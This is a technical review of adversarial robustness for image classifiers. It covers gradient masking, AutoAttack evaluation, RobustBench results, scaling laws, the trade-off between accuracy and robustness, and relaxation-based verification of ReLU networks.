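| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
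| 2-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both radii, which is good evidence that the bending causes the failure. It is less useful for saving time, because its penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM. By a simple count of forward and backward passes, five-step PGD would take about as long. At 8/255, two-step PGD did slightly better than GradAlign. At 16/255, however, its results had a standard deviation of 14 points, so two steps can be too few.

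The weight of the penalty also needs tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised it from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and used 2.5 on SVHN at 8/255. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a newer fast training method, uses a weight of 0.2 on every dataset when it tests GradAlign, so its results may understate how well GradAlign works outside CIFAR-10.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, examined which training pictures set off the collapse. The network studied was trained at 16/255 with random starts and collapsed in the ninth epoch. Lin points to "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose one-step perturbation fails to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Suppressing them can prevent the collapse. Perturbing the weights during training can also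 prevent it, by disrupting what Lin calls pseudo-robust shortcuts, which let the network resist the one-step attack without becoming robust.

### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is one form of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradients it follows are uninformative, even though the perturbation ball still contains inputs that the network misclassifies. In the FGSM-trained networks, masking stopped only the single-step attack, and PGD easily found the misclassified inputs. In other defences, masking stops PGD too, often because of a component that the designers added on purpose.

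Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers proposing them claimed, but did not prove, robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partially, within the original papers' perturbation limits.

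Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of false robustness. The first is a step in the network that has no useful derivative. A defence called thermometer encoding replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding, and the accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone had an accuracy of 47% under attack, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

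Randomness can have a similar effect, because one random draw gives a poor estimate of the gradient. One ImageNet defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They had ruled out testing over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over random draws reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

Gradients can also vanish or explode in a very long computation. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean each picture before classification, and the cleaning took too many steps to differentiate reliably. Its claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% once the attack used approximate gradients.

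Gradient masking often shows up in a defence's own test results. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker who can see the network should do at least as well as one who cannot. Random guessing should not find mistakes that gradient-based attacks miss. Allowing larger perturbations should make attacks more successful, and with no limit they should always succeed. Thermometer encoding failed the second of these checks, because perturbations made for a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.

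The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. One was PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. It contains no component that blocks gradients, and gradient attacks succeed against it on many pictures. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for masking themselves. PGD training may be less prone to learned masking because a single bend in the loss surface is not enough to misdirect an attack of several steps. The other defence trained on one-step attacks together with perturbations made for an earlier network. It was weak, with 15% accuracy at a radius of 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

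### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence by hand, which takes skill and makes results hard to compare. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without tuning. It combines four attacks, and a picture counts as correctly classified only if none of them makes the network misclassify it.

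| Attack | What it guards against | Largest shortfall against the best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy, a PGD that adjusts its own step size | A badly chosen step size | 89 points |
| APGD with a rescaled margin as its loss, aimed at one rival class at a time | Gradients that vanish because the logits are large | 12 points |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer | Failures specific to maximising a loss in a fixed ball | 59 points |
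| Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores | Missing or misleading gradients | 70 points |

The second attack deals with a flaw in cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying them all by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the probability of the second class becomes about e^−200, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input. Croce and Hein's loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. This ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 both before and after the multiplication. For one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy, APGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with the rescaled loss.

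The shortfalls in the table are the reason for combining attacks. Each is the gap between one attack and the best of the four on the network where that attack did worst. FAB failed on every picture that one defended CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

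Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the worst case, an MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The exception was a network whose authors had already tested it with 180 restarts of PGD, and the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

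Networks trained with ordinary adversarial training lost little accuracy in this re-evaluation. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of the TRADES network fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, so the smallest differences mean little. Randomised defences did worse, losing more than 10 points of accuracy in seven of nine tests.

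Many researchers still rely on other tests. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) repeat Croce and Hein's counts but test their own classifiers with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They report about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.20 and rightly call this robustness empirical. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the reported accuracy of all nine MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's study, so a gradient-free test would be a useful check on the 52.9% figure.

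### RobustBench's rules and adaptive attacks

RobustBench ranks networks using AutoAttack, a fixed test that works best on networks that do not interfere with it, so it restricts which networks it accepts. A network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output every time for the same picture, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These restrictions rule out the main sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that they may bias the ranking, since they could exclude a defence that works. They preferred this to publishing inflated scores, and said they would lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests for such defences exist.

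Even a network that meets the rules may have a weakness that AutoAttack misses. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a specific defence after its details are final. One such attack took about three points off the score of the RobustBench network mentioned earlier.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, describes several more cases. One is diffusion purification, which adds random noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation as well. Kassis and colleagues reported in 2025 that the robustness of this defence collapses when the evaluator computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly, neither of which earlier tests had done. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this. The defence resembles PixelDefend,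 which had failed for similar reasons seven years earlier.

The other cases involve more conventional networks. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES itself can mask gradients at certain settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight β. Guo and colleagues found a subtler problem, in which one term of the attack's loss dominates the gradient and pushes the search in a poor direction. Their attack, which treats the terms separately, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Talluri's summaries need some caution, because Talluri writes that AutoAttack lowered most of the scores in Croce and Hein's study by more than 10 points, when it did so for 13 of 49.

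### What surviving an attack is worth

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack is better, so it helps to compare attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) gives every attack the same number of passes through the network and keeps the best perturbation each one finds. It then scores each attack by how far its results are from the best results at each radius. A perfect score would mean only that no other attack in the comparison did better, since all of them could miss the same mistakes by the network.

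Proofs give a firmer check than attacks, but they are available in only a few cases. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one using FGSM with random starts and one using PGD, and computed their exact robustness at ε = 0.1. The FGSM-trained network was robust on 96.8% of test images, compared with an estimate of 97.53% from a PGD attack. For the PGD-trained network, the figures were 96.7% and 97.66%. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study had been trained so that its robustness could be proved. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and the proven lower bound was 93.32%.

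In all three cases, a strong attack came within one percentage point of the proven figure. But these were MNIST networks, and they were either very small or built to be verified. Wong and colleagues could not verify their networks at ε = 0.3 in a reasonable time, nor any network trained on a larger dataset. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the evidence is less direct. Mądry and colleagues' network had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD in 2017 and 44.04% under AutoAttack three years later, after researchers had worked hard to find better attacks. This small drop makes it unlikely that a new attack would sharply reduce the network's accuracy, but it does not put a lower bound on its true robust accuracy.

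## How robust are the best adversarially trained classifiers, and at what cost?

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy under attack has risen from about 45% in 2017 to about 74%. The table shows this rise for networks on RobustBench. It gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack, or under another attack if that lowered accuracy further.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
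|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A much larger network, with additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated pictures | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million pictures from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

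The network in the last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and it still led the ranking in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the networks on RobustBench, instead puts MeanSparse first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is the same network with an added operation that removes small variations in its internal signals. An adaptive attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network, so the apparent gain was probably gradient masking.

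Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Their network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes how the patches relate to each other. This may be the best result so far, but it comes from their own test, and RobustBench did not list the network in April 2026. Bunzel notes that nothing on RobustBench is newer than 2024.

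Accuracy under attack is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes. The leading network on RobustBench scores 42.66% at 8/255, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the highest entry in Bunzel's survey has 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.80% on clean images. This network also uses MeanSparse. Adaptive attacks lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse networks by more than two points on both CIFAR datasets, so the ImageNet figure may also be too high.

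### Robust overfitting and the need for data

Much of the rise came from overcoming a shortage of data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training makes networks less robust on test images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this pattern in a small CIFAR-10 network trained with 10-step PGD. Its test accuracy under attack peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this produces the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images that adversarial weight perturbation addresses. Rice and colleagues reported that plain PGD training, stopped at the peak, matched the gains of almost all newer methods at the time, including TRADES.

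Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially robust generalization requires more data*, had already given a reason to expect such a gap. They studied two classes that form Gaussian clouds around opposite centres. In an example with 10,000 coordinates per input, each coordinate is +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, with all signs reversed for the second class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

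With one training example, each weight is the correct +1 or −1 plus noise of size 5. Over 10,000 coordinates, the correct parts add up to a margin of about 10,000, while the noise shifts the margin by only about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.4 lowers the margin by 0.4 times the sum of the absolute weights. Because of the noise, the absolute weights average about 4.07, so the margin drops by about 16,300 and the attack nearly always succeeds.

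Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The average absolute weight falls to about 1.17, so the attacker can remove only about 4,700, and the classifier withstands nearly every attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in their model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates, whatever the learning method.

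### Unlabelled and generated pictures

The additional examples do not need human labels. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to predict labels for 500,000 other photographs, then did adversarial training on the combined set. Their network, in the third row of the table, was smaller than the TRADES network in the second row but scored 6 points higher under attack.

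*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows the separate effects of additional training data and network size. Its networks are WideResNets, which are named for their depth and width, so WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. According to RobustBench, training on additional photographs raised this network's accuracy under attack from 57.14% to 65.87%, a gain of almost 9 percentage points. The smaller WideResNet-28-10, also trained on additional photographs, scored 62.76%, about 3 points lower than the larger network.

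From 2021, researchers replaced the additional photographs with pictures from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model can learn from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training pictures alone and then produce an almost endless supply of variations, which makes it hard for the classifier to memorise its training set. The quality of the pictures matters as well as the quantity, since in the table 50 million pictures from a better generator gave a higher accuracy than 100 million from an earlier one.

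Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures in the training of one vision transformer and tested it with 40-step PGD:

| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images raised both accuracies by about 17 points. They also seem to have removed robust overfitting, because Wu and colleagues did not stop training early and still gained from training for longer. With 2,000 passes through the data, using a larger transformer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training the smaller one for 6,000 passes instead raised it to 72.52%. The larger transformer reached the record of 74.97% after 10,000 passes.

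Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, attributes strong results on ImageNet to larger networks. Small design changes also helped. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers significantly improved robustness. The improvement was even larger against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

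New training methods have contributed less recently. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares several on CIFAR-10. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, reached 81.11% accuracy on clean images and 50.09% under AutoAttack. The paper's own method reached 82.76% and 51.65%, a gain of less than two points on each measure in six years.

### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far adversarial training could improve with more data and larger networks. They did 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters and 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero when they match.

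They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures, which one can write as

L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ʳ/Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ˢ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third remains no matter how large both become, and only better images can reduce it. The formula predicted the losses well for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it.

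The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation: for good generators, the network and the training set should each grow roughly with the square root of the total. By this rule, the 2023 record network was too large for the computation it used. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their 73.71% result used more computation.

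The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Progress towards that ceiling is very slow. For one of the better generators, with an FID of 1.76, the loss can never fall below 0.56, and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, several thousand times as many as in the record run, would bring it to 0.61. Because of the attack steps, each training update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

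This estimate extends the fitted curve far beyond the data, to hundreds of millions of times the computation of the largest run. It also assumes one family of networks and one training recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will need better algorithms and architectures, and the vision transformer's 74.97% suggests that architecture can make a difference. The estimate is a good reason not to rely on scaling the 2024 recipe, but it provides little evidence about what other recipes could achieve.

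### Do people see through the attacks?

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer showed their original class. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret images, classified the attacked versions. The three people then classified the originals. On average, their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions.

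If people got all the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four classifiers recognised its class, or if one person recognised it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had made the picture look recognisably like an object of another class. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

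The human figure is close to the predicted ceiling, but neither estimate is precise enough for the match to mean much. Only three people took part, all from the research team. The attacks targeted the network, so attacks designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. The study gives good evidence that a change of 8/255 can make people misclassify pictures this small. However, invalid pictures make up only about 7% of the test set, so they explain roughly a quarter of the network's errors.

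### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually give a network's clean accuracy without saying how well an ordinary network would do. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 networks on RobustBench, using published results for ordinary networks. The gaps in this table are average losses in percentage points:

| Collection and ball | Networks | Gap to a matched architecture | Gap with exact matches only | Gap to the best ordinary network |
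|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The matched comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of its 184 matches are approximate because Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The approximation matters most on CIFAR-100, where only ten networks have an exact match and the gap for those ten is 3.5 points smaller. On ImageNet, every match is exact.

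The averages also mix old and new networks. On CIFAR-10, the average clean accuracy of robust networks was 84.56% for those published in 2020 and 93.16% for 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores 93.68%, about two points below the ordinary WideResNets in Bunzel's comparison, which score 95% to 96%. But it was trained on 300 million generated images that they didn't have, so an ordinary network trained on the same data might be further ahead. Progress has been slower on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust networks still trail the best ordinary network by 21 points on average.

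### Is the loss unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features each equal a small number η times the label, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

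Suppose there are 900 weak features and η = 0.1. Each one is only weakly correlated with the label, but their average has a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1/30, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. The average then has a mean of −0.1 times the label, and the same classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1.

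No other way of combining the features avoids this conflict. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example have the same distribution as those of an ordinary −1 example. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak features point to −1. In attacked data, the right answer is usually +1, because the strong feature is correct 95% of the time. In clean data, this combination only arises when the strong feature is wrong, so the right answer is −1. A classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so it must give the same answer in both. Answering +1 adds 0.95 to robust accuracy for every 0.05 it adds to clean error, a ratio of 19 to 1, and no other combination of feature values gives a higher ratio. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is robust on at most 19% of examples, and one that is robust on 95% must misclassify at least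 5% of clean examples.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that real photographs contain non-robust features, which predict the label but which an attacker can reverse. They chose a random class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, perturbed the picture until an ordinary network predicted that class, and gave it the new label. The new labels look random to a person, yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class of unaltered pictures. If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore these patterns, we should expect some loss of clean accuracy.

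Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They found that any two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, almost seven times the usual perturbation radius of 8/255. Balls of that radius around the two pictures do not overlap, so a classifier could in principle give every point in a ball the label of its centre. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to find such a classifier or to make it work on new pictures.

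The distances alone cannot settle the dispute, because Tsipras and colleagues' example would pass the same test. With 900 noisy features, even the closest pair among 50,000 random examples would typically differ by about 3 in some feature, or 15 times ε, yet the trade-off still holds because it concerns new examples from the whole distribution. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid pictures also show that an attack can sometimes produce an image that people see as another class, even though no actual photograph of that class is nearby.

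There is better evidence that current networks lose more clean accuracy than they have to. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, more training data raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Another example is MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists its accuracy as 83.08% on clean images and 41.80% under attack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. MixedNUTS therefore gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point under attack, though part of the gain may come from extra data used to train the ordinary network. Much of the loss in Bunzel's averages is probably avoidable, although some trade-off may be unavoidable at 8/255.

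### Do robust networks categorise as people do?

If adversarial training makes networks ignore patterns that people cannot see, it might also make them classify more like people. A 2020 experiment, cited in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), gave some support for this. It used MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures designed to make an ordinary and a robust network disagree, and people tended to agree with the robust one.

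Reznik and colleagues took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of them confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. They produced 1,008 pictures, and 60 participants chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

On pictures designed to make two of the classifiers disagree, the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because whenever two disagree, a person's choice must match exactly one of them. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. According to the study's simulations, a classifier that truly categorised like the participants would have scored about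 86%.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy under attack and agreement with people. They did not test ordinary networks, so the results do not show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to human judgement. The pictures also lie outside the small balls around real photographs that adversarial training covers.

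## How can a relaxation prove that no small perturbation changes the answer?

Even a long attack can miss a misclassified point. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after a PGD attack of 200 steps with ten random restarts, at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found a point in the same ball that the network classified as a two. A verifier has to rule out every such point, so it must account for the whole ball at once.

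### The verification problem

For a picture x with a known label, the verifier must decide whether

min over x′ in the ball of dⱼ(x′) > 0

for every rival class j, where dⱼ is the true class's logit minus the logit of j. The smallest of these minima is the lowest margin in the ball. Each rival gives a separate minimisation problem, so a CIFAR-10 picture needs nine.

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), and let there be one rival class:

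h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
margin = 3.5 − h₁ − h₂

If both units are on, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If both are off, the sum is 0. The lowest margin is therefore 1.5, so the network is robust.

This argument covered the four on/off patterns of the two units. Within each pattern the network is linear, and finding the minimum is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves efficiently. But the number of patterns can double with every unit. Thirty units can have over a billion patterns, and the smallest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained has about 8,300 hidden units. Many units are stable, meaning that they stay on or off throughout the ball, so only the remaining, unstable units add patterns.

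Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but if we could always decide quickly whether one exists, we could also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

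*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that encode such formulas as networks with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) can represent the clause above, since it outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, and 0 for the other seven assignments. Two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero is a satisfying assignment, so a verifier that determines whether such an input exists also determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

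NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers settled all 100 of these formulas, which had up to 100 variables, but no verifier can rely on checking every pattern.

### Interval bounds

A relaxation avoids checking the patterns one by one. If the margin is positive everywhere in the relaxed set of outputs, the network is robust at the picture. If it isn't, the network may or may not be robust there.

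Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, it is convenient to describe the intervals by their centres μ and radii r:

μ′ = Wμ + b
r′ = |W| r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The second formula uses them because in the worst case every input change pushes the result in the same direction. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both bounds.

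In the example, the inputs have centres (0, 0) and radii (1, 1). The first layer gives centres (0, 0) and radii (2, 2), so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2. The margin is then at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the answer stays the same. However, h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), so they cannot both equal 2. The bound includes this impossible case because each interval is computed separately, ignoring that the two units depend on the same inputs.

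This loss can grow quickly with depth. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Applying this layer twice without ReLUs gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so each output lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic doubles the radius at each layer and gives −4 to 4. After 20 such layers, the intervals would be 1,024 times too wide.

Some of the looseness in the bound is easy to avoid. Suppose the margin in the example comes from a true-class logit of 3.5 + h₁ and a rival logit of 2h₁ + h₂. If we bound the logits separately, the true-class logit is at least 3.5 and the rival is at most 6, so the lower bound on the margin is −2.5. Gowal and colleagues instead subtract the logits before bounding them, which cancels one h₁ and brings the bound back to −0.5.

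IBP is attractive because it needs little compute. It uses two matrix multiplications per linear layer, so bounding the outputs for a whole ball of inputs takes about as much compute as running the network on two images.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Write z for the input of an unstable ReLU, h for its output, and l and u for the lower and upper bounds on z. The triangle relaxation replaces h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

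h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph of the ReLU between l and u. A stable unit needs no relaxation, since h is always 0 or always z.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying it to both units gives

margin ≥ 3.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5

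This proves that the network is robust. The x₂ terms cancel because the relaxation, unlike the intervals, keeps the link between the units and their inputs. The bound is still 1 below the true minimum of 1.5. At the input (1, 0), for instance, both units output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5.

Relaxing every unstable ReLU in this way turns the verification problem into a linear program. Solving it would give the best bound that these inequalities allow. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, point out that solving it is still impractical, because the program has as many variables as the network has activations and the verifier would have to solve one for every picture and every rival class.

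### A bound from one backward pass

Wong and Kolter use duality to avoid solving the linear program exactly. Every linear program that minimises an objective has a dual that maximises one. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum, even if the point is not optimal. A verifier can therefore use any valid dual point that is quick to compute. Wong and Kolter showed that a network almost identical to the one used in backpropagation can compute such points.

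The computation starts at the margin and works back towards the input, keeping a coefficient for each unit and a running constant. Going back through a linear layer works as in backpropagation. At a ReLU, there are four cases:

- If the unit is always off, its coefficient becomes 0.
- If it is always on, the coefficient stays the same.
- If it is unstable and its coefficient is negative, a larger output would lower the margin. The upper line of the triangle then replaces the unit, which multiplies the coefficient by u/(u − l) and lowers the constant.
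- If it is unstable and its coefficient is positive, a line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 replaces it. Such a line never rises above the ReLU.

At the input, this leaves a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Its minimum is its value at the original picture minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, the same formula that gave the worst case for a linear model. For the example network, the pass goes as follows:

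| Margin expressed in | Coefficients | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Unit outputs h₁, h₂ | −1, −1 | 3.5 |
| Unit inputs z₁, z₂ | −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Network inputs x₁, x₂ | −1, 0 | 1.5 |

The lowest value is 1.5 − 1 × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as from the triangle, without any linear-program solver.

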